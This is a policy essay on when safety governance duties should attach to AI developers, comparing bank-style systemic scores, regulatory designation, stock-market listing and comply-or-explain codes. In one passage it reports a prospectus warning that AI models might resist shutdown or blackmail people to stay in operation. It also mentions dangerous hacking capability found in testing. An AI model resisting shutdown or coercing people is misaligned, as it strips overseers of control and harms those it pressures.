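Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. To learn whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try. The duty to isolate the model from outside systems should therefore begin when the developer decides to run such a test, because by the time a test confirms the ability, the most hazardous part of the work is over. The incident shows that a trigger tied to a product or a test result would come too late for a smaller company doing the same work. It is not evidence that current triggers miss OpenAI, which is almost certainly a large frontier developer under California law.

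Timing is also a problem for permanent governance duties, because a company cannot recruit suitable directors in the week after a bad test result. A law could trigger these duties at a lower capability level, as an early warning. For example, a developer would have to form a risk committee once its model gave experts some help with known weapons, before any of its models could help a beginner.

### A score like the one for large banks

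Bank supervisors can estimate how much damage a bank's failure could do without predicting whether the bank will fail. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, identifies "global systemically important banks", whose failure could harm the world economy. These banks must be able to absorb larger losses than others.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. Supervisors collect data from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. For each of 13 indicators, they divide a bank's figure by the sample total and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. They group the indicators into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score. The table shows the categories beside measures that a similar score for AI developers might use.

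| Category | What the Basel Committee measures | Possible measures for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans and other commitments | Compute used in a year for training, testing and internal work |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Use of its models outside its home country |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial institutions; securities issued | Products and models that depend on its models; outside systems its agents can enter |
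| Substitutability | Assets held for customers; payments; underwriting; trading | Hospitals, banks and power companies that could not quickly switch to another supplier |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | Agents running inside the company with little supervision |

A hypothetical bank might score 300 points for size, 200 for interconnectedness, 100 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 100 for complexity and 50 for substitutability. Its final score is the average, 150, which is above the cut-off of 130, so the bank counts as systemically important. The requirements become stricter with every additional 100 points.

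The Committee deliberately measures the effect of a failure and ignores its likelihood. Doing the same for AI would be a great advantage, because nobody would have to know whether a laboratory's yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A careful developer would get the same score as a careless one with similar models, and could object to that. But the duties exist to make developers careful and to let others check that they are, so a company should not avoid a safety audit by saying it would pass.

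A score can still miss a company whose failure matters. The Committee never listed Silicon Valley Bank as systemically important, yet when the bank failed, the US government considered the danger serious enough to guarantee all its deposits.

The Basel method scores each bank as a share of the total, which would work badly for AI. If every bank doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same. That is reasonable if supervisors want to know which banks matter most, but if every AI developer's models became twice as dangerous, the scores should rise. A score for developers should therefore use fixed scales.

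Averaging is a bigger problem. The Basel categories include nothing like dangerous capability, so an AI score would need a sixth category for it. Suppose each category were scored out of 100. The 300-person laboratory might get 90 for capability, 6 for size and zero in the other four, which averages 16. A popular chatbot company could average 35 without a high score in any category. Any cut-off low enough to include the laboratory would also include the chatbot company, and probably many others.

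In 2013 the Basel Committee found that the substitutability category was raising some banks' scores more than it had intended, particularly those of banks that dominated payments or held assets for customers, so it capped the category at 500 points. An AI score would need the opposite kind of rule, under which a very high mark for capability was enough by itself to trigger the duties. But capability tests would then decide the most important cases, and the problem of who runs them would remain.

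The data would also be poor at first. Banks report most of these figures under established accounting and supervisory rules, and those with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13. AI developers have no agreed way to count agents or dependent products. Even with good data, choosing the weights would require judgement. The Basel Committee gives each category 20%, which is simple, but no experiment shows that complexity matters exactly as much as size.

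A score is more promising for deciding how heavy a covered developer's duties should be. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that no bank joined or left the G-SIB list in 2025, but Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a level and Deutsche Bank moved down one. AI developers could similarly move from an internal to an outside audit as their scores rose, so that crossing a single threshold would not trigger every duty at once.

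### Designation in Europe

Under the Basel Committee's method, supervisors can designate a bank that scores below the cut-off, though the Committee expects them to do so rarely and to support the decision with evidence that others can check. Designation of this kind can also be the main trigger, with an authority using published criteria to decide whether the duties apply to a particular company or model.

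The European Commission has this power over general-purpose models below the AI Act's compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to *Article 51*, a copy of the provision from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Besides the numbers of users and the training data, Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists several criteria for this decision, including the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training), the types of input and output it handles, and the compute used to train it. The Commission can estimate compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training. It weighs the criteria together, so a model that was small and cheap to train could still qualify because of its capabilities.

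A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only with detailed new reasons and at least six months after the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under this power by December 2026. The lack of designations is weak evidence that the power is unnecessary, because the scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

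The European power would probably not cover the 300-person laboratory, because it applies to models and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A law aimed at harm from internal work would need a power to designate the developer itself.

### The MetLife case

The United States has such a power for financial companies. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. It can do this if the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The power does not extend to AI developers, because it covers only companies with at least 85% of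 their revenue or assets in finance.

The council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. Only MetLife sued, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. According to Courthouse News, MetLife complained that the council had relied on "unsupported guesswork" and "vague standards".

On 30 March 2016, federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council*. The council had indicated in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed that the distress had already happened and considered only the consequences, much as the Basel Committee does. Collyer objected that the council had changed its approach while insisting that it had not, but she did not rule that regulators may never use the new approach.

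Collyer found a similar change in how the council interpreted a threat to financial stability. The council stated in its decision that MetLife's distress could seriously damage the economy "but never explained how it would result", in a passage quoted by Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, and she held that this refusal was unreasonable in itself.

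The government appealed, and the Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, argued that the ruling left one of the world's largest and most connected financial companies with less oversight than before the crisis. A court dismissed the appeal in January 2018 at the request of both sides, three years after MetLife sued. By the end of that year the council had released the other three companies.

In 2019 the council issued guidance that made designation a last resort, for use only if regulators could not deal with a risky activity across the whole market. The guidance also required the council to compare costs with benefits and to assess how likely the company was to get into distress. The council removed all three requirements in 2023 and proposed restoring them in March 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). Under the proposal, it would also suggest steps that a company or its regulators could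 take to avoid designation. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the council would look first at activities across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

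The council's history makes financial regulation a weaker precedent for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. American financial regulators have argued for years over whether to supervise companies or activities, and the policy has changed with the administration.

### Accuracy against legal certainty

Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that a company should be able to work out its duties from the law. Its accountants can quickly check whether it meets a revenue threshold, but it has to guess how officials will weigh a list of criteria when they decide which companies to designate. A rival with better connections may escape designation, and investors may hesitate to fund a start-up that could acquire expensive duties without warning.

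Supporters of designation reply that certainty is of little use if the law covers the wrong companies. A developer can calculate that it is below the threshold of 10^26 operations and still have a model as capable as those above it. It can also plan its training to stay below it. An authority can respond to both problems, and to methods of building AI that lawmakers did not foresee. Fixed thresholds are also subject to politics, as the late changes to California's revenue threshold showed.

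Litigation is a stronger objection. A dispute as long as MetLife's would outlast several generations of AI models, and a developer with billions of dollars can afford good lawyers. But MetLife won because of how the council reached its decision. A clearer statute could have prevented both faults that Collyer found, by specifying whether the likelihood of failure mattered and whether the council had to weigh costs. A statute could also keep the duties in force while a company appealed.

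Jonathan Gould, who worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer and is now a member of the council, defends the requirement to weigh costs in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. He says that it helps to determine whether supervision would reduce the risk. That is a fair question about any designation, but for catastrophic AI risks the answer again depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

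Suppose that governance duties would cost the 300-person laboratory $20 million a year and halve its risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the duties would prevent an expected 50 deaths a year, at $400,000 each. If it is 1 in a million, they would prevent an expected half a death a year, at $40 million per death. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so designating the laboratory would easily pass a cost-benefit test on the first assumption and fail it on the second. The authority could offer only a range of guesses about the benefits to weigh against costs that the company could document precisely.

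An AI law could therefore let the authority designate a developer based on evidence of what its models can do and how much damage they could cause if its safeguards failed, without proof that failure is likely. To limit this power, the law could restrict designation to developers that train general-purpose models and require the authority to publish its reasons. The choice of duties would depend partly on their cost, and for a 300-person laboratory, a named officer, secure testing and an annual outside review might be enough.

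Designation also needs protection against favouritism, because governments may want to spare their own leading developers. Under a useful Basel Committee rule, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to reduce the bank's requirement than to increase it. Supervisors from other countries need stronger evidence to propose an increase than a reduction.

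## Stock-market listing as the trigger

Regulators can check whether a company's shares trade on an exchange without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Lawmakers who use listing as a trigger can also borrow from codes for listed companies, which have covered boards, risk management and audit for more than 30 years. But those codes were written to protect investors, and a developer's investors are not the people most at risk from its models.

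### Why governance duties came with a listing

A pension fund that owns 0.1% of a large company usually doesn't notice when managers waste money, and it has little reason to look. If the fund spent $100,000 to stop managers from wasting $10 million, its share of the saving would be only $10,000, so selling the shares would be cheaper. When every shareholder reasons this way, none of them holds the managers to account. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, described this problem and argued that scattered shareholding had left the managers of America's largest companies in control of property they did not own.

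Governance rules require independent directors and auditors to monitor managers, and require the company to publish figures that any shareholder can read. Investors in a start-up need less help, because a venture fund that puts in $50 million can insist on a board seat and monthly accounts before it pays. Listing therefore became a proxy for having many small owners who cannot negotiate such terms.

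### Comply or explain in Britain

In 1991 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of the Cadbury chocolate company. Polly Peck, a fast-growing conglomerate, had recently collapsed after publishing accounts that gave investors little warning. While the committee was working, investigators found that the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

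The committee's December 1992 report set out a short code of best practice on matters such as non-executive directors and audit committees. The stock exchange made each listed company state whether it had followed the code and explain any departure. The committee did not ask Parliament to make the code law because it feared that companies would then do only the minimum the wording required. Later reviews expanded the code into today's UK Corporate Governance Code, which the FRC maintains.

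The Code consists of principles and provisions. The principles are broad, for example that the board should set the company's purpose and values. Companies must apply all of them and say how, an approach called "apply and explain". The provisions are more specific, for example that a chair should not stay for more than nine years and that the board should have its performance reviewed every year. A company may depart from a provision, but the UK Listing Rules then require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains.

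Suppose a company wants to keep a chair who has served for 11 years. It must say in its annual report that it has departed from the provision on tenure and explain why. Shareholders can read this before the annual meeting, question the directors and vote against the chair's re-election. If at least 20% of votes go against the board on any resolution, under another provision the company should say how it will consult shareholders and should publish an update within six months. No official decides whether the chair should go, so the system relies on shareholders to judge whether the company's reason is good and to care whether it is.

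The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, published in March 2026, sets out what counts as a good reason. A company should describe the circumstances, justify its alternative arrangement, address any risks the departure creates and say whether and when it will comply, all in clear, persuasive language. The FRC praises Rolls-Royce's explanation for appointing a remuneration committee chair who had served only five months on the committee, rather than the 12 set out in the Code. The company named the provision and described her relevant experience, including four years on its audit committee. As a weak example, the FRC quotes a company whose directors simply "determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively".

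#### The record since 2022

Each year the FRC examines a sample of annual reports, which covered 100 companies in both 2025 and 2026. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) gives the latest.

| Year of review | Companies reporting at least one departure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
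| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the large fall in 2024 mainly to companies gradually moving off old executive contracts. Under those contracts, many companies had been paying executives more generous pension contributions than other staff, contrary to a provision of the Code. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure from that provision. Comply or explain worked well here, because companies that could not change at once disclosed this and changed later.

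The rise in 2026 came in the first review under a new edition of the Code. The FRC says it prefers a thoughtful departure to mechanical compliance, so the rise is not necessarily a bad sign. The compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the Code works, and the quality of companies' explanations matters more.

The quality of companies' explanations has long been disappointing. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance was rising but that companies often gave standard explanations when they departed from a provision. In 2023 the regulator still found unexplained departures and few reports of a "consistently high standard", according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. According to the March 2026 guidance, several companies that claimed full compliance had departed from a provision without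 disclosing it, which is a more serious fault. By November nearly all the companies in the sample that reported a departure were naming the provision, but the regulator still thought the explanations could improve.

These weaknesses exist even though the system's readers have money at stake and can understand the subject fairly easily. Fund managers know why it is a problem for a board chair to stay too long, but far fewer could tell whether a developer had a good reason for not testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

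#### Risks to the company

Provision 29, a newer part of the Code, looks more useful for safety. It applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026 (Macfarlanes, *Corporate Law Update*, 2026). The board must review the company's risk management at least once a year and declare whether its "material controls", operational as well as financial, work. If a frontier developer listed in London, its safety tests might well be material controls, because a serious accident could ruin the company, but the board would decide whether they were.

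The risks that listed companies report are mostly dangers to the company. In the 2026 sample, 68 of the 100 companies considered AI somewhere in their risk framework. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a company worried that AI will help hackers attack it. A frontier developer's safety duties instead concern the harm its own systems might do to other people.

### Hong Kong and the United States

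Hong Kong's exchange also has a comply-or-explain code, but it combines the code with mandatory rules. A listed company must have an audit committee and at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board, and it must make certain disclosures. It may depart from the code's provisions if it explains why in an annual governance report, and may ignore a further set of recommended practices without explanation.

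Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in January 2026, have to report on this basis. Under the code, the board should review risk management and internal controls every year, but there is no provision on testing models, securing weights or publishing a safety framework.

Hong Kong's separate code for environmental and social reporting comes slightly closer. It covers "product responsibility", under which companies should report or explain their policies on product safety, the number of complaints they receive and the percentage of products they recall for safety reasons. These measures suit a toy manufacturer better than an AI developer, which cannot easily recall an open-weight model. The number of complaints would also be little evidence of whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

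American exchanges mostly make their governance rules mandatory. Nasdaq requires an ordinary listed company to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee made up entirely of them, and can delist a company that refuses. A few disclosure rules use "comply or explain" instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, requires a company to say whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, and to explain why if either is missing.

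Nasdaq tried to extend the method in 2021 with a rule that companies should have a minimum number of women and minority directors or explain why they did not. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in December 2024. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, should not have approved the rule because it was not sufficiently related to the purposes of the securities law, such as protecting investors from fraud. An exchange that adopted a comply-or-explain code on AI safety could face the same objection, so American lawmakers who want such a code would be wise to pass a statute.

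Congress has tied a risk-committee requirement to stock-market listing before. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve had to require a risk committee at publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, a threshold Congress raised to $50 billion in 2018. But banks also had a specialist supervisor that could examine the committee's work, and listed AI developers have no equivalent.

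### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic is the best case for seeing what listing adds, because it set up many of its governance arrangements before it sold shares to the public.

The most visible addition was the prospectus. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that AI used to help build later models might pass on flaws that would be hard to detect.

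A long list of risks isn't necessarily candid, because companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. In a reading of the document, thezvi argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

SEC staff review a prospectus for its disclosures to investors and do not assess whether the business is safe. Anthropic first submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026. A table of the company's contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). In November Anthropic disclosed that these obligations came to $895.4 billion, a figure the public might not have learned without the listing.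 The figure probably matters for safety too, because a long pause in sales would be very expensive for a company with such large commitments.

#### New legal duties

Listing also made it riskier for Anthropic to get its statements wrong. If a prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Someone who paid $83 for a share and later sold it at $50 could claim up to $33. A person harmed by a model whose faults the company had concealed would get nothing under this law unless they also owned shares.

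US law prohibits fraud in both private and public share sales, but a class action is much easier to bring when shares trade publicly, because a court can presume that investors relied on the market price. Once a developer is listed, an executive who exaggerates its safety testing in an interview risks a class action.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting and, at large companies, requires an outside auditor to check them. These requirements start with a newly listed company's second annual report, which for Anthropic should be the one covering 2027. The auditor will check whether the company counts its revenue correctly, but not whether its safeguards stop people from making weapons. The Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, but an employee who reports a danger to the public would have to rely mainly on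 laws such as SB 53.

SEC rules adopted in 2023 to inform investors are also useful for safety. They normally require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify, but California's SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A listed developer might therefore have to tell investors about a theft that it did not have to report to California.

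#### Who controls the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
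| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

The co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it, so public investors could vote unanimously for or against a safety proposal and still lose.

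The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to hold the company to its mission. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

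The trust elects three of the seven directors directly and nominates a fourth, though news reports often say it chooses all four. Boston 25 News reports that the fourth cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq excuses a controlled company from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, but still requires an independent audit committee. This exemption lets Anthropic's president sit on the nominating committee, giving a company insider a say over the director who could hold the deciding vote on the board.

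The trust can only change the directors; it cannot dismiss the chief executive or overrule a decision to release a model. All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests.

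Anthropic's main safety arrangements do not come from its stock-market listing. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that the company's trust existed by 2023, when it chose one of five directors. The board also has a safety committee, whose members, according to Reuters, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Nasdaq does not require the company to have or keep this committee.

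#### Whether listing makes a developer more cautious

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects the company to disclose much more information once it is listed, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. That seems likely, at least for information that affects the share price.

A listing may also discourage safety delays. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so a delay that upset investors would now visibly reduce their wealth. Gadinis notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, when the founders and the trust agreed and the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as safety required. Nobody yet knows whether a fall in the share price would weaken that commitment.

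Research on other industries gives some reason to worry that listing could weaken a developer's safety work. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared US companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The study used stock-market swings shortly after filing, which affected whether companies went ahead, to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups. Listing reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, and skilled inventors left. The study did not measure safety work, but that work also pays off slowly and depends on keeping specialists.

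Pollution is closer to the problem of AI safety because it harms people outside the company. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) examined US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After allowing for industry, location and other differences, independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur environmental penalties. Private companies with financial sponsors, such as private equity funds, did not differ from listed companies. These results undermine the idea that shareholders' scrutiny reliably protects people outside the company. They do not suggest that privately funded AI developers are safer than listed ones, because most of those developers also have outside financial backers.

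### Where a listing trigger fails

The most serious fault is that shareholders can lose less than the public can. Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, and three more months of testing would cost it $5 billion in profit but reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. The disaster would do $20 trillion of damage, so the tests are worth $20 billion to society, four times their cost. Shareholders, however, can lose no more than the value of their shares, so the tests are worth at most $2 billion to them, and they would be better off without the delay.

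Large index funds complicate this argument because they own shares in nearly every listed company. A disaster that ruined airlines and insurers would hurt them too, so they have some reason to want the tests. But the founders can outvote them at Anthropic, as Elon Musk can at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

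Comply or explain works only if shareholders can act on a bad explanation, and several of the most important listed developers don't have shareholders who can. The British government may also refocus company reporting further on investors and creditors. It began consulting on the changes in September 2026, according to Travers Smith's *Quarterly Listed Company Update* (2026).

Shareholders' legal rights can sometimes protect the public, and they do not always depend on a listing. In 2015 three people died after eating ice cream made by Blue Bell, a privately held American company. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the board appeared to have had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety. The court reasoned that food safety was too important to leave entirely to management at a company that makes only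 ice cream. Directors of any Delaware corporation, listed or not, have the same duty, but a shareholder has to bring the case.

#### Staying private

A developer can avoid a listing trigger by staying private, without making its models any less dangerous. OpenAI, for example, has put off its listing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) links the delay to growing concern about safety. A safety law that applied only to listed companies would not cover OpenAI while it remained private, even though it is one of the two or three leading developers.

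Companies used to list because they needed the money, but Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to thezvi, and private investors had valued it at $965 billion before it sold any shares to the public. American law normally requires a company with more than $10 million of assets to start publishing reports once it has 2,000 shareholders on its register, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors. But employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund usually counts as one holder however many people have invested in it. A developer with good advisers can therefore stay below these thresholds for a long time.

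Attaching heavy safety duties to a stock-market listing would give a developer one more reason to delay it. Companies can also leave the market. The accounting firm Grant Thornton (2025), which reviews the governance reports of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, found 215 available reports in 2025, down from 253 a year earlier, after several delistings. The companies may have left for reasons other than avoiding governance duties, such as takeovers, but a code that applies only to listed companies no longer covers them.

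Listing also comes too late. Seven months before its shares began trading, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems. If listing had triggered a duty to have a risk committee, that duty would have begun on 19 November, after the decision was made.

#### AI units inside large groups

When a developer is part of a larger listed company, the public may learn little about it. US companies report results by business segment, based on how their managers divide the business. Alphabet's segments are Google's services, its cloud business and a group of smaller ventures. Alphabet groups the cost of developing general AI models with other central expenses, so readers of its accounts cannot tell how much Google DeepMind spends, in total or on safety. Meta's AI work is mostly inside the segment that contains Facebook and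 Instagram.

A listed company must disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. An accident that cost $100 million would equal 20% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and investors would certainly want to know about it. For a group with revenue of $100 billion, the same accident would equal 0.1%. The group would have a much better argument for not disclosing it, although lawyers also consider other factors, since a small loss can reveal a large problem.

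### Safety scores and listing status

If listing made developers safer, listed developers might score better in independent comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies using outside experts' judgments of areas such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The table gives the December 2025 scores, on a scale where 4 is roughly an A and 1 is roughly a D.

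| Developer | Score | Listed when scored, directly or through a parent | Listed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No | No |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

The five private developers averaged 1.66 and the three listed ones 1.39. Almost the whole gap comes from Anthropic, without which the private average falls to 1.41. Scores also vary much more within each group than between the two. Among the listed developers, for example, Google DeepMind scored about twice as much as Alibaba. Eight companies are too few to show either that private developers are safer or that listing makes no difference.

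A larger study suggests the same. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how far their public conduct matched their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI, which was private, scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only six of the 16 companies were private at the time, so at least five of the ten listed companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so these companies may have guarded their weights well, but being listed had not made them show this publicly.

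The developers that listed in 2026 offer a slightly better test, because researchers can compare the same company before and after listing. The comparison will still be difficult, because SB 53 took effect in the same month that Zhipu and MiniMax listed, and all the developers were releasing far more capable models during the year. A change in Anthropic's score could come from its new shareholders, from new laws or from the discovery that Mythos was good at hacking.

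### Social footprint instead of listing

Some legal scholars think the line between public and private companies is in the wrong place for many duties, not only those concerning AI. Langevoort and Thompson (2013) argued this in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act*, soon after Congress made it easier for American companies to stay private. In their account, securities law's demands on large companies serve partly to protect investors and partly to meet a wider demand that powerful institutions be open about what they do and answer for it. That wider demand depends on a company's social footprint, which is its effect on employees, customers, communities and others who may own none of its shares, and the number of registered shareholders is a poor measure of that effect.

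OpenAI, for example, affects hundreds of millions of people, yet it must publish fewer reports than a listed company with 40 staff and one experimental drug.

Lipton (2020) points out in *Not Everything Is About Investors* that journalists, unions, regulators and rival businesses have long used documents that companies wrote for shareholders. When a large company stays private, all of these groups lose that information, although nobody decided that they should. Lipton proposes that securities law continue to serve investors, while a separate set of disclosures, designed for the public, would apply to large companies whether or not their shares were listed.

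Requiring both private and listed developers to make safety disclosures to the public would answer two of the objections to a listing trigger. A developer could not avoid the duty by staying private, and it could not leave out a danger to the public because the danger was too small to interest investors. The rules could require developers to report dangerous capabilities directly, whereas a prospectus mentions them only as a threat to the share price.

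The proposal also has difficulties. People living near a data centre or in the path of an epidemic can't escape the risk by selling shares, as investors can, so public disclosure protects them only if a regulator, a court or at least a persistent newspaper acts on it. "Social footprint" is also too vague to put in a statute. Lawmakers would have to define it by a measure such as user numbers or revenue, and the law would then have the faults of that measure.

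The European Union has already made this change in sustainability reporting. A 2014 law required large "public-interest entities" with more than 500 employees, chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers, to report on environmental and social matters. It covered about 11,700 companies. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 extended the duty to all large companies, listed or not, which would have brought the total to about 50,000. It also required companies to report both how they affect people and the environment and how environmental and social matters affect their profits, a distinction missing from investor-focused risk reports.

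Businesses complained about the cost, and the EU narrowed the reporting duty before most of the newly covered companies had published a report. In early 2026 it limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Listing still does not affect whether a company is covered. But a safety law that copied those thresholds would miss a 300-person AI laboratory. Because a company must exceed both thresholds to be covered, the law would also exempt a developer with 900 staff and billions in revenue.

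## Applying a comply-or-explain code to privately funded developers

A company listed in London must explain to its shareholders any departure from its governance code, but a privately funded AI laboratory could ignore the same code without outsiders noticing. In the United States, a private company normally publishes no annual report, and no stock exchange checks whether it has explained a departure. Its few large investors have little need for a published explanation because they can ask the founders directly.

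To apply a comply-or-explain code to a privately funded developer, lawmakers have to replace what a stock-market listing would provide. They need a law or contract that obliges the developer to explain itself, a reader who understands the explanation and has a reason to care about it, and something the developer stands to lose if it explains badly or not at all. Britain has tried to provide these for large private companies and companies owned by private equity firms, and the European Union has tried to do so for AI models.

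### Large private companies in Britain

BHS, a privately owned chain of department stores, collapsed in 2016 with a large pension deficit, and about 11,000 people lost their jobs. Such failures persuaded the British government to ask more of private companies. *The Wates Corporate Governance Principles for Large Private Companies* (FRC, 2018) explains that private companies traditionally reported less because they did not raise money on public markets. But they too enjoy limited liability, and when a large one fails it can hurt workers, suppliers and customers as much as a listed company can. This argument does not depend on protecting shareholders, so it applies to AI developers more easily than the usual case for listed-company codes.

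The government's 2018 regulations, through their *Statement of Corporate Governance Arrangements* (2019), require a company to report publicly on its governance if it has more than 2,000 employees, or if it has turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion. Charities, community interest companies and companies that already have to publish a governance statement are exempt. A company can choose which governance code to apply, but its directors must name the code, describe how the company applied it, and give reasons for any departure. If the company applied no code, they must explain why and describe what it did instead.

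The duty usually starts or stops a year after a company crosses the employee threshold. An established company that first passes 2,000 employees in 2027 does not have to report for that year, but must report for 2028 if it is still above the threshold. If it shrinks below the threshold in 2029, it must still report for 2029 and can stop in 2030. This delay keeps companies near the threshold from moving in and out of the duty every year, but it would give a fast-growing AI laboratory an extra year without the duty.

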